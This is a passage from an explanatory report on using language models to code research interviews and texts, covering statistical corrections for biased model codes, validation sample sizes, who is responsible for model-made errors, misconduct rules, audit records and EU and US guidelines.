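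A regression needs the same two steps. The team regresses the model's codes on group membership, then regresses the model's errors on group membership within the validation sample and subtracts the second coefficient from the first. In the example, this gives 7 − 7 = 0.

### Coding some cases more often than others

A simple random sample works badly for rare categories. If 1% of passages mention a serious side effect, 200 random passages will contain about two such mentions, far too few to show how often the model misses them. The team would do better to hand-code a larger share of the passages it suspects of containing one, but it must then correct its estimates for the oversampling.

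Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, does this by weighting each hand-coded case by its known chance of selection. It replaces the code of every passage with

$$\tilde{y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is a prediction of the human code, $R_i$ is 1 if people coded the passage and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the team selects the passage for hand-coding. The team then runs its regression on $\tilde{y}$.

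Suppose that the team hand-codes a random 100 of 10,000 passages, so $\pi$ is 0.01. The prediction for one passage is 0.8, meaning that it probably contains a complaint, but a human reader would find none and code it 0. The passage keeps the value 0.8 if nobody codes it, and gets 0.8 + 100 × (0 − 0.8) = −79.2 if somebody does. A value of −79.2 is far outside the range of a code, but the average over the two possibilities is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × (−79.2) = 0, the correct code. Over many passages the extreme values cancel out, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

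For the rare side effect, the team could hand-code half of the 300 passages the model flagged and 100 of the 9,700 it did not. Each checked passage would represent two passages in the first set and 97 in the second. The method fails if some passages have no chance of being selected, for example because the coders skip every interview longer than an hour.

The predictions come from a small program that learns from the expert codes, using the language model's label and anything else known about the passage. The team splits the data into parts (five in the paper's tests) and predicts each part with a program trained on the others, so that no program predicts answers it has already seen.

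Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In the 17 that measured how common a category was, the model was Flan-UL2, a downloadable model from 2023. The table shows four of these tasks, each with about 500 texts and 100 expert codes. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error, and all figures except accuracy are in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Bias of the model's codes alone | Typical error, expert codes alone | Typical error, corrected |
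|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 9.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The correction removed nearly all the bias in every row, but only the rows where the model was fairly accurate showed a clear improvement over using the expert codes alone. In the emotion task, the uncorrected codes had the smallest typical error, at 2.9 points, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. A researcher relying on them would have been much too sure of the result.

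### How many cases to code

In simulations by Ludwig and colleagues, a few hundred human-coded cases were enough to correct the bias from a model's coding errors. They used 10,000 bills from the US Congress that trained coders had sorted into policy areas. They repeatedly drew 5,000 of the bills, used the human codes for only 250 of them, and estimated how a bill's topic related to, for example, its sponsor's party. They tested four models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini. The uncorrected estimates were substantially biased in most set-ups, while the corrected ones were reliably unbiased and had confidence intervals of about the right width. Results were similar with human codes for only 125 bills. The corrected estimates were also more precise, on average, than estimates from the human codes alone.

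Bills are easier to code than interviews, and since the human codes are public, the models may have seen some of them in training. If so, the models' codes would look more useful than they would be for a private dataset. The correction would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how good the model is.

The number of human-coded items a study needs depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas and an R package for calculating this number, and warns that planning a study as if the model's codes were human ones leads to samples that are too small.

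If 30% of group A and 40% of group B really blamed side effects, and the model had the same error rates as before, a study using only human codes, 200 per group, would detect the difference about 56% of the time. Adding the model's codes for 1,000 people per group raises this to about 67% at full weight and 81% at the best weight. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take about 355 people per group with human codes alone, so in this example a mediocre model saves the coders from coding roughly 300 interviews.

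### Testing 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues measured how often a model's codes lead to a wrong conclusion, and tested 21 ways of using human codes to prevent this. A team could hand-code cases picked at random, those the model was least confident about, or those a program predicted the model was likely to get wrong. It could then analyse the human codes alone, use them to replace some of the model's codes, or use them to correct the result. The last two options also needed a model, which could be one picked at random, GPT-4o, or the one that did best on the human codes. That gives seven possible analyses for each of the three ways of picking cases.

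Using only 100 human codes, the analysis reported a false difference about 10% of the time. Replacing some of the model's codes with human ones, without correction, gave false differences 30–38% of the time, because most of the data still contained the model's errors. How the team picked the cases had little effect.

Both correction methods reduced false differences. With 100 human codes, confidence-driven inference, which chooses cases by their predicted errors and weights the model's codes, brought them down to about the nominal 5%. Design-based supervised learning also cut them sharply. But the corrected analyses missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixtures did, by up to 60 percentage points.

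This increase is less serious than it sounds. Analysing an uncorrected mixture means treating thousands of model codes as if they were correct, which makes significant differences easy to find whether or not they exist. An analysis of 100 human codes alone, 50 per group, has a standard error of about 9 points for a gap between two groups near 30%, so it will usually miss any difference smaller than 18 points. A correction can improve on this only as far as the model's accuracy allows.

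More surprisingly, 1,000 human codes alone cut the overall risk of a wrong conclusion to about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. Ludwig and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding the model's codes always helped. The amount of uncoded text may partly explain the difference. Ludwig's team had 20 times as many bills as human codes, whereas Baumann's team included datasets in which people had coded up to 70% of the texts, which leaves the model little to add. The studies also scored the methods differently. Ludwig's team measured how far the estimates were from the truth, while Baumann's checked whether they fell on the right side of a significance threshold.

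If a study has 2,000 interviews, which coders could get through in a few months, the best choice may be to hand-code a good share of them and skip the model. The case for correcting a model's codes is much stronger with 200,000 documents.

### Training a small model on the expert codes

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin and colleagues' study of Rohingya refugees and their hosts, argues that a team that must hand-code some cases anyway could use them to train its own program. On the F1 score, which falls when a method misses a code or assigns one wrongly, the study's small programs averaged 0.542 and ChatGPT 0.414. Having ChatGPT write extra training examples for the small programs did not improve their score (0.541). The programs' codes also gave estimates close to those from the sociologists' codes, with much smaller standard errors.

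Another advantage of small programs is that no interview needs to leave the university. But they need a lot of expert work. The sociologists coded 789 interviews, or about 10,000 answers, and a team with 400 coded cases could not expect the same results. The comparison with ChatGPT also dates from 2023, and newer models are much better coders.

A small program can also be biased. Egami and colleagues object that using its predictions directly gives valid results only if the program captures the true pattern, which nobody can normally guarantee. In their tests the problem was mild, and 95% confidence intervals contained the truth 91–95% of the time. The correction works on any set of predictions, so a team can use whichever coder agrees better with the experts, small program or language model, and then correct the result.

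### Checking a model without human codes

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a check for cases where human codes are unreliable. Human coders get tired, interpret instructions differently and cost money. The check uses the idea from regression that a good model should be able to reproduce the data it was fitted to.

If a model codes a news headline as negative, for example, the researcher asks it to write 100 negative headlines on the same subject and in the same style, then measures how close they are in meaning to the original. The label passes if the new headlines are about as close to the original as they are to one another. Two further tests guard against a model that is merely consistent with itself. When the model codes its own headlines, it must assign the label it wrote them for at least 90% of the time, and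 headlines written for different labels must differ clearly in meaning.

Hansen applied this to two sets of 100 sentences from financial news that five to eight people had already labelled, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Where the people had all agreed, 82% of the model's labels passed the check and 92% matched the human label. Where they had often disagreed, 68% passed and 65% matched. The model and the people differed on 36 sentences, all of which the people had called neutral. The check supported the model's label on about half of those the model called positive and all of those it called negative. Some of these sentences look like news that could move a share price, so the people may have used "neutral" for cases they were unsure about.

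The check's main weakness is that the same model does the coding and the writing. Hansen acknowledges that opposite errors in the two steps could cancel out and go unnoticed, but considers this highly unlikely. Errors that cancel out seem more likely with dialect. A model that associates African American English with anger may code a calm speaker as angry, then write passages that sound like that speaker when asked for angry ones in a similar style. The wrong label could then pass all three tests. The check also rejects some sensible labels, and researchers can't use it for topics such as hate speech if the model refuses to write examples.

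Even a perfect version would only accept or reject labels. It would not show how much the model overstates complaints in each group, so it could not correct the comparison.

Having a model label passages it wrote itself is more useful as a cheap test of a coding scheme before anyone pays for human coders. When Hansen replaced three sentiment labels with five, the model correctly labelled its own "mostly negative" passages only 5–7% of the time. A team that got this result would know to merge or redefine the categories.

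### When the experts disagree

Every correction treats the human codes as the truth. If the coders read a complaint into 5% of the group B patients who did not make one, the corrected estimate for group B will approach 33.5% instead of 30%. Coding more patients will not remove this error. Egami's team lists this sensitivity to the expert codes as a limitation of its method.

Cheap coders may not provide an independent check on the model. Hansen cites an estimate that 33–46% of workers on crowdsourcing sites use language models to do their tasks. If they do this when coding a validation sample, the team will be comparing one model's output with another's and may find misleadingly few errors.

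Dropping the cases on which coders disagree, as Baumann and colleagues did for their experiment, would be a mistake in a validation sample. The sample would no longer be random, and it would lack the ambiguous cases, where a model probably makes most of its errors. The measured error and the correction based on it would therefore both be too small.

When coders disagree, keeping the disagreement in the data is better than forcing a yes or no. If two of three coders think a patient blames side effects, the team can record 0.67, and the formula for averages works as before. The result is then the share of patients a typical trained coder would mark, which differs slightly from the share who blame side effects. The team can also run the correction once with each coder's codes. If the gap between women and men is 6 points with one coder's codes and 1 point with another's, the finding depends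 on what "blame" means, and readers should know this.

Sometimes the disagreement shows that nobody has defined the concept. Ludwig and colleagues ask researchers whether they would trust the codes from any procedure, however expensive. If so, they should apply that procedure to a small sample. If not, they could define the concept as whatever a particular model produces, which removes the error by definition, but the result may change with the next model. Ludwig and colleagues recommend studying where the model and the experts disagree, since this can help to work out what the concept should mean. The blood-pressure team might read together the interviews in which a patient says the tablets "didn't agree with me", decide whether this counts as blaming side effects, and recode the sample under the new definition.

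## Who is responsible for an analysis made with a model

Suppose the blood-pressure team skips the hand-coding and publishes the false finding that patients in group B blame side effects more often than those in group A. Some clinics then start to treat complaints from group B as exaggerated. A year later another team codes the interviews by hand and finds no difference. Different people may have to explain the error, correct the record and bear the consequences. A journal's editors can retract the paper without knowing why the model failed, and a university can discipline an author who cannot explain the error.

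### What each party controls

| Party | What it controls | What it can know | What it has accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The model, the prompt, the hand-coding and the wording of the paper | The data, and the model's error rates if they measure them | Responsibility for the whole paper, under journal rules |
| University | Accounts, training and investigations | Its contracts, but rarely the details of one analysis | Investigating misconduct; legal duties over personal data |
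| Ethics board | Whether the study goes ahead, and on what conditions | The plan the team submitted | Protecting participants |
| Journal | Publication, corrections and retractions | The manuscript and whatever the authors disclose | Its own editorial policy |
| Provider | Training, updating and withdrawing the model | How it built the model, but not what the study measures | Very little, under its standard terms |

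In the United States, stopping a harmful finding is largely outside an ethics board's job. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on policy, among the risks they weigh. The way clinics treat group B after publication is one such effect.

Providers make users responsible for checking output. In the December 2024 version of its terms of use, OpenAI warned individual users that "Output may not always be accurate" and required them to evaluate it before using or sharing it. Anthropic likewise tells business customers not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. Outside Europe, OpenAI's terms limited what a user could recover from the company to the greater of $100 and the amount paid in the previous 12 months. A researcher with a $20-a-month Plus account could therefore recover at most $240.

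It is reasonable to hold researchers responsible for what a code means, because OpenAI cannot know what the blood-pressure team counts as blaming side effects. It is less reasonable to hold them responsible for facts that only the provider has, such as when it changed the model.

The university may deserve more responsibility than it usually gets. If it licenses one model for all staff and recommends it for analysing interviews, it has helped choose the model. A doctoral student who used that model because a supervisor said so had very little say in the choice, but journals treat student and supervisor simply as authors.

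### Why a model cannot be an author

In February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals and publishers, stated that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. It also cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement, because it is not a legal entity. Under COPE's position, authors are responsible for everything in the manuscript, including the parts an AI tool produced. If they used such a tool to collect or analyse data, they must name it and describe how they used it.

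The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, takes the same view in *Use of AI by Authors* and warns that hiding the use of AI may be misconduct in some circumstances. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations. The section makes humans "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of anything they generate with AI.

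A good reason to hold authors responsible for an analysis made with a model is that they agree to it. They put their names on the paper and take the credit, and ICMJE's conditions for authorship include agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work. A co-author who never saw the prompts has accepted this too. ICMJE gives a weaker reason, that humans are responsible because AI tools cannot be. That does not follow without a further premise, since it is also possible that nobody is responsible.

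The rule is also vague about what authors must do. ICMJE tells them to review and edit the output carefully, which makes sense for a paragraph of prose. But if a model has coded 10,000 passages, reviewing every label would mean doing the work the team wanted to avoid. The nearest equivalent is checking a validation sample, which ICMJE's advice to authors doesn't mention.

### What researchers did in 2023

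Early evidence of how researchers handled responsibility comes from *I'm categorizing LLM as a productivity tool* by Kapania, Wang and colleagues (2024). They surveyed 50 researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, and interviewed 16 in October and November 2023. All had used language models in their research, and 13 of the 50 had used them to analyse data.

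Thirty of the 50 people reported ethical problems with language models in their projects, ten were unsure, and ten reported none. The most common concerns were data privacy (19 people), authorship and disclosure (16), harmful outputs (14), copyright (11) and consent (10).

The interviewees did much less about these problems than their worries suggested. Most saw no need to tell their ethics board about using a language model. One told students to treat it like any other productivity tool and compared it to the grammar checker Grammarly. Others limited the model to a few tasks or discussed its use in team meetings, and one team decided against using it for qualitative analysis. Several put off ethical questions, citing deadlines, funding or pressure to publish, and one said of the model's bias, "I don't know how to figure it out."

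The sample was small, and the team recruited it largely through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts, so the percentages are a poor guide to the field. The surveys of 2025 and 2026 described earlier mostly asked about use, training and checking, so they cannot show whether attitudes to responsibility have changed. Using a model to write analysis code has clearly become ordinary. A lack of guidance still seems to have been a problem for the policy researchers surveyed in 2026, and disclosure was still patchy in the health studies that Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues reviewed.

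### The responsibility gap

One of Kapania's interviewees described responsibility for a harmful output as moving up a chain, from the user to the researcher, then to the researcher's advisor or to OpenAI. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that such a chain may end with nobody. Matthias reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
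2. A machine that learns behaves in ways that depend on what it learned, which neither its maker nor its operator fully determines.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do. The argument seems to fit language models well, because the blood-pressure team did not train the model and cannot inspect it, and the provider does not know about the study.

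Later philosophers have questioned whether the responsibility gap is one problem. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish between having someone to blame, someone who can explain what happened, and someone who takes care to prevent it. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that the gap exists. In research, a false finding may be tolerable when nobody is to blame, since honest science produces many such findings, but it is much worse when nobody can explain or correct it.

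The most convincing answer for data analysis is that researchers who choose an instrument take on a duty to validate it, even if they cannot see how it works. A nurse who measures blood pressure cannot see inside the device either, but clinics know that a cuff that is too small reads too high on a large arm, which is a differential error, and they are expected to check for it. Not understanding the electronics would not excuse a clinic that used one small cuff on everybody.

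This answer works because a finding depends on error rates, which a team can measure without understanding the model. Nobody can predict whether the model will mislabel a particular patient, but if the team in the earlier example hand-coded 200 patients in group B, they would find that the model overstates complaints there by about 11 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.8. Matthias's premise is therefore mostly false of the numbers that go into the paper, although it is true of single labels.

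Researchers bear more of the burden with a model than with a blood-pressure cuff, because the maker of the cuff tests it for a stated purpose, whereas the provider does not test its model on the team's codebook. The provider can also change the model overnight. An agent makes analytic choices as well as measurements, and there is no expert coding to compare those choices with. The equivalent duty is to read the agent's code and list the choices it made, which takes more statistical skill than coding interviews. Authors without that skill should find a colleague who has it or not use the agent.

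### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose the authors hand-coded a random sample, corrected the estimates and still published a difference that does not exist. This will sometimes happen by chance, even if they do everything properly. It can also happen because the human coders shared the model's bias about a dialect. People who believe in a responsibility gap and people who defend a duty to validate would agree that the authors deserve no blame for chance, and probably little for the coders' bias unless the risk was obvious. The authors must still explain and correct the result, which they can do because they have the hand codes.

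The two views lead to different conclusions if the authors never validated the model. Under the gap argument, they would be excused because they could not have foreseen these particular errors, but they could have measured them. Coding 400 interviews by hand at 20 minutes each takes about 133 hours, or a little over three weeks for one person. Researchers have also been publishing evidence of unequal errors since at least 2023. The authors are therefore responsible in every sense, including blame, though less so if a supervisor gave them neither the time nor the training.

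The argument for a responsibility gap is strongest when the provider changes the model without notice. Suppose the team validates the model in March and finds that it overstates complaints by 4 percentage points in both groups. In May the provider replaces it with a model that overstates them by 4 points in group A and 11 in group B. The team then codes the main sample, gets 34% and 41%, subtracts 4 points from each, and reports 30% and 37% as corrected rates. The 7-point difference between the groups is entirely due to the new model's error.

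Even so, the authors had some control. A team that used a chat website for a months-long study, instead of requesting a dated version of the model through an API, accepted an avoidable risk. A team can also have the model code the validation interviews in the same run as all the others, in random order. If the model then changes halfway through, the change affects both sets alike, and the correction still works on average. If a provider altered a version it had promised to keep fixed, most of the blame would move to the provider, although under its terms the authors would probably receive little compensation and still have to correct the paper.

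### When an error becomes misconduct

US rules limit research misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) covers research funded by NIH and other public health agencies. It defines fabrication as making up data or results. Falsification includes changing or omitting them so that the record misrepresents the research. A finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from accepted practice in the field, and the evidence must show that misconduct more likely than not occurred.

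The researcher must also have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees these cases, explains the three terms in its *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026). Acting intentionally means aiming to carry out the act, and acting knowingly means being aware of it. Acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. To show recklessness, an investigator must show that the researcher knew of the risk "under the particular circumstances", not just that the researcher should have taken more care.

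Unchecked model output is hard to classify under this rule, because a researcher who never learned that models invent quotations did not know the risk. OpenAI's general warning that output may be inaccurate would probably not change that by itself, since ORI considers the particular circumstances. A researcher who found two invented quotations in a pilot and then printed 30 more without checking them would be in a much worse position. The rule therefore gives some protection to researchers who don't look for errors, which is an odd incentive, though journal rules and training make ignorance harder to claim each year.

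The following classifications are judgements about how the US rule would probably apply, since there are few cases to go by.

| What the authors did | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Disclosed the model, checked it by hand and still got a wrong result | Honest error |
| Disclosed the model but never checked it | Poor practice; reckless only if they knew of a specific risk of false data and ignored it |
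| Printed quotations that the model had invented | False data, and misconduct if they knew or were indifferent to a known risk |
| Wrote that trained people had coded the interviews when a model had | Falsification, and hard to explain as a mistake |
| Tried 48 configurations and reported only the one with the desired result | Usually treated as bad practice, but arguably falsification by omission |

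ORI issued guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026. According to the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, ORI treats undisclosed use of AI to generate or process data as possible evidence of fabrication or falsification. Disclosure helps but does not protect a use that departs from accepted practice. If an AI tool alters research data, the researcher must prove that it was an honest error. Researchers also cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because the National Science Foundation's definition of misconduct, which NIH (2026) quotes, covers acts that a person commits through AI-based tools.

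A validation sample is useful evidence for a researcher who says an error was honest. ORI's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) lists factors for committees to consider, including whether the researcher took reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and whether others could easily have made the same mistake.

ORI counts falsifications that all support the hypothesis as evidence of intent, because honest mistakes normally point in different directions. A model's errors often point in the same direction, so committees may need to rethink this sign of guilt. In the blood-pressure example, the model's errors favour the hypothesis that group B complains more, although nobody altered any codes. A researcher who deliberately picked the most convenient configuration would also leave no altered codes, which is one reason LLM hacking is hard to detect afterwards.

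The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity, which the academies' federation ALLEA revised in 2023, defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, without a test of the researcher's state of mind. It separately lists other unacceptable practices, including hiding the use of AI in creating content or drafting publications. A European committee could therefore criticise undisclosed use without first deciding whether it amounts to falsification. The code leaves sanctions to national bodies and institutions, so the same conduct may have different consequences in different countries. ALLEA expects to publish the next revision in 2028, and AI is among the topics under discussion.

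### Cases so far

No journal or investigator appears to have publicly blamed a language model's analysis of research data in a retraction, correction or misconduct finding from 2025 or 2026. The AI cases that have attracted attention mostly concern invented references and undisclosed generated text, which a reader can spot without seeing the data.

This is weak evidence that such analyses have been sound. With two weeks of 2025 left, ORI had released only two misconduct findings of any kind, compared with about ten in a typical year, according to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025). Retraction statistics are not much better evidence. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI sorted the retractions of 2025 by keywords in the recorded reasons and noted ethical breaches linked to generative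 AI. Such a count can include a model's faulty analysis only if somebody has found and recorded the fault.

More cases may come to light as journals apply newer rules. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's 2025 guidelines recommend retracting papers over undisclosed AI involvement or serious concerns about who is accountable for the research. A journal can retract a paper on these grounds without proving that the result is wrong.

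Misconduct law will also not cover many errors that matter. *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* warns that researchers may unintentionally fabricate or falsify data more often because generative AI invents information. Most such errors would not meet the US definition of misconduct, so fixing them would depend on authors being willing and able to publish ordinary corrections.

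### What an audit needs

Another team can investigate a disputed finding only if the authors kept the right records.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and dates of each run | See whether the model changed during the study |
| Every prompt the team tried | See whether the team chose the prompt for its result |
| Raw answers, including refusals | Recount the codes and check how the script treated unclear answers |
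| Hand codes and the method of drawing the sample | Recalculate the error rates in each group |
| Original transcripts | Compare codes and quotations with what people said |

Some institutions already ask researchers to keep or report records of their AI use. The *Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head and Neck Surgery*, in "Use of Artificial Intelligence", requires authors who use AI for analytical work to provide the full prompt, the date and time, and the tool and its version. The University of Arizona tells researchers to keep copies of all chat logs. The European Commission's guidelines suggest giving similar details and, where relevant, the prompts and outputs. But ORI's guidance does not specify which AI materials to keep, according to "The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance", an analysis by the consultancy Ankura. The analysis adds that the evidence may be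 on personal devices, in browser sessions or in chat histories that are difficult to recover after an allegation.

Good privacy practice makes an analysis harder to check. If the model provider retains no data, the team's log is the only record of the prompts and answers. That log contains participants' words, so it needs the same protection as the transcripts. A team that promised participants to delete everything after a year may also have promised to delete the evidence for its findings. It would do better to tell participants at the start that it will keep a secure record for checking. Under the US rule on research misconduct, intentionally or knowingly destroying relevant records after learning of an allegation is evidence of misconduct.

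Even complete records do not allow a full audit once the provider has retired the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, for example, so nobody can repeat the analysis of sports-accident interviews that Martínez-Pernía's team ran there. An auditor could still compare the saved codes with the transcripts, recalculate the statistics and measure the error rates, but could not test whether a small change of wording would have reversed the finding, or give the old model matched texts in two dialects. The auditor also could not rerun the prompts to confirm that the saved answers came from the model and that nobody edited them afterwards.

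Depositing the log with a university archive when the team submits the paper would protect it from later edits, but not from earlier ones. A local model avoids most of the problem because the team can keep the model's files with the data. The files of a small model such as gpt-oss-20b cost almost nothing to store. The team should also save the software that runs the model, since a different version of it can produce different answers from the same files.

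## What guidelines ask, and how to combine the safeguards

Research bodies have written many of the safeguards described so far into guidance, most of it voluntary. The guidance has gaps, and some safeguards interfere with others, so each team still has to decide how to combine them.

### The European Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) contain recommendations for researchers, universities and funders. The Commission published this third version on 8 May 2026, and *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) describes the revision as limited and technical.

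Under the guidelines, researchers are accountable for whatever they produce with AI tools, and a tool cannot be an author. COPE and ICMJE take the same position.

Researchers should also disclose substantial use of AI, which does not include basic editing help. The 2025 version of the European Commission's *Living guidelines* included interpreting data analysis, but not coding, among its examples of substantial use. The 2026 version adds using a model "as a method or source", which clearly covers using one to code interviews. Researchers should name the tool, its version and the date, and explain how it affected the research. They should release prompts and outputs "if relevant".

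In its main text, the Commission advises researchers not to give other people's personal data to external AI systems unless those people have consented and the researchers have a clear purpose. It adds in a footnote that another legal basis could justify the processing, which matters to the many European universities that rely on the GDPR's research exception instead of consent. The Commission does not define "external", but it tells researchers to check who manages a tool and where it runs, and recommends that universities provide tools they govern themselves where possible.

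The 2026 version also covers AI tools that other people bring to a conversation, a change the Commission highlights in its announcement, *Updated guidance on generative AI in research*. This applies to video interviews, where a participant's automatic note-taker may send the interview to a company that the consent form never mentioned.

The guidelines are weakest on checking results. The Commission calls cross-validation important, especially in automated data analysis, because it is hard to see how a model reaches its answers. It does not explain what to compare the answers with, or how many to check. A team could have a second model repeat the coding and say it had cross-validated, although both models may make the same mistakes. Comparing the model's codes with a random hand-coded sample, separately for each group, would be a much better way to follow the advice.

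None of this is binding, but the Commission also recommends that funders require good practice from the researchers they fund and ask applicants how their projects will use generative AI. Funders could enforce these requirements by writing them into grant agreements. According to the publishers' association STM, in *EU COM group on generative AI use in science*, the Commission has set up working groups on declaring AI use and two other topics, so the disclosure advice may change again.

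### Other rules and checklists

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed standard for health researchers. It has 19 items divided into 50 subitems, 32 of which apply to every study. Under it, researchers report the model's version and settings, how they developed the prompt and what data they used to develop it. They also describe the people who coded the data, how much of it more than one person coded, and how well those people agreed.

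The standard may not cover a study that uses a model only to code interviews. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues such standards, lists this one as applying to studies that develop, tune, prompt-engineer or evaluate a language model. Writing and testing a coding prompt arguably falls within that scope. Even so, no checklist item explicitly covers error rates in each group that the study compares, the type of account used, or how long the provider kept the data. Authors could therefore complete the checklist and still leave out the facts that readers most need to judge bias and privacy.

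*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), written for business researchers, focuses on how results vary with the configuration. It recommends treating models like a team of human coders by trying three to five wordings of each question, running each wording 5 to 20 times, using up to three model families, and reporting how far the results agree.

Its tests show why. Six language models each made 20 choices between pairs of business models. Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose option A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose option B 85% of the time. In another test, telling GPT-5 to reason more raised its average score for a business plan from about 55 to 65 out of 100. The amount of reasoning is therefore worth reporting, though Gallifant and colleagues do not include it in their example settings. Which business is better is partly a matter of opinion, so models would probably agree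 more when applying a well-defined code.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* gives social scientists a workflow in Python and R that focuses on open and local models. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) covers cases where a model proposes the categories and there are no expert codes to compare with. In those cases, researchers should check the list for categories that overlap or are too broad or too narrow.

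| Rules | Who must follow them | What they require | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | Nobody, unless a funder or university adopts them | Tool, version, date and effect on the research; prompts and outputs if relevant | None |
| NIH rules on controlled-access data | Researchers approved to use the data | Name everyone who will use the data; keep the data out of public AI tools | Violation of the data use agreement; NIH can withdraw access |
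| COPE and ICMJE | Authors at journals that follow them | Name the AI tool and describe its use | Correction or retraction; hiding AI use may be misconduct |
| TRIPOD-LLM (Gallifant and colleagues) | Authors, if the journal requires it | Model, settings, prompts, human coders, ethics approval | The journal can send the paper back |
| *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* | Nobody | Agreement across wordings, runs and models | None |

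The rules with real consequences concern disclosure and access to data. A team would face no penalty under them simply for failing to measure its model's errors within each group.

### How far the AI Act's research exemption reaches

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, exempts systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not the user's profession. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general products, so the exemption does not cover a researcher who uses them to code interviews. According to the act's introductory text, available on the website AI Act Explorer, systems outside the exemption remain subject to the law even when they are used for research.

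This makes little practical difference to most studies. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk explains that the law sorts AI systems by risk and imposes no obligations on those with minimal risk. High-risk uses are in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Coding finished interviews to publish averages involves no decisions about individual participants, so it is probably a minimal-risk use.

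A university that uses AI systems has a general duty concerning its staff's knowledge of AI. The EU softened this duty in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which requires organisations to take measures to support this knowledge rather than to ensure a sufficient level of it.

Under the act, participants have a right to know when a chatbot is interviewing them. The act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets this ban as covering emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice or face. Coding transcripts for anger therefore falls outside it, but a team that wants to use a model to detect anger in recordings of employees should take legal advice first.

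A team that builds its own tool has a better claim to the exemption, at least until it shares the tool. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that the exemption covers use within a research project but may not cover publication. Uploading a model to a public repository could count as placing it on the market, even if it is free. Heavy obligations would follow only for regulated kinds of AI, so sharing a small interview-coding program probably wouldn't trigger them, but it is less clear whether sharing a modified general-purpose model would. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised to prioritise guidance on the research exemptions.

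A system exempt from the AI Act is still subject to the GDPR, so the exemption does not relax the rules on sending interviews to a provider.

### Whether guidance changes practice

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined 2,143 papers that eight leading social science journals published between 2022 and late 2025. In 27 of them, researchers used a language model to measure a social concept, making 50 such measurements in total.

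The papers reported no validation for eight of the 50 measurements. For 29, the researchers did not try to define the concept and referred to it by a single word or short phrase, such as "offensive". Only four of the 27 papers explained how the researchers turned the model's answers into codes. Some checks were also very small. In one, people coded 50 of 68,000 posts, a sample that would contain about one example of a category found in 2% of posts.

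Poor documentation probably predates language models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, researchers set out to repeat the coding in 14 political science papers, but most had no published codebook. The researchers had to reconstruct the instructions from each article's description, and used GPT-5.5 to help draft them.

These figures cannot show whether guidance works, because many of the papers were published before it. The Commission launched its guidelines in 2024, and TRIPOD-LLM appeared in January 2025. No study seems to have compared papers published before and after such guidance, or journals that require a checklist with those that don't.

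Some researchers evidently knew how to validate a model but did so selectively. One team had a model code headlines for four concepts and checked only the one most central to its paper. Desai and colleagues suggest that researchers may skip checks more because of their priorities than because they lack methods. If so, editors who rejected papers without error rates would probably improve validation more than another set of recommendations would.

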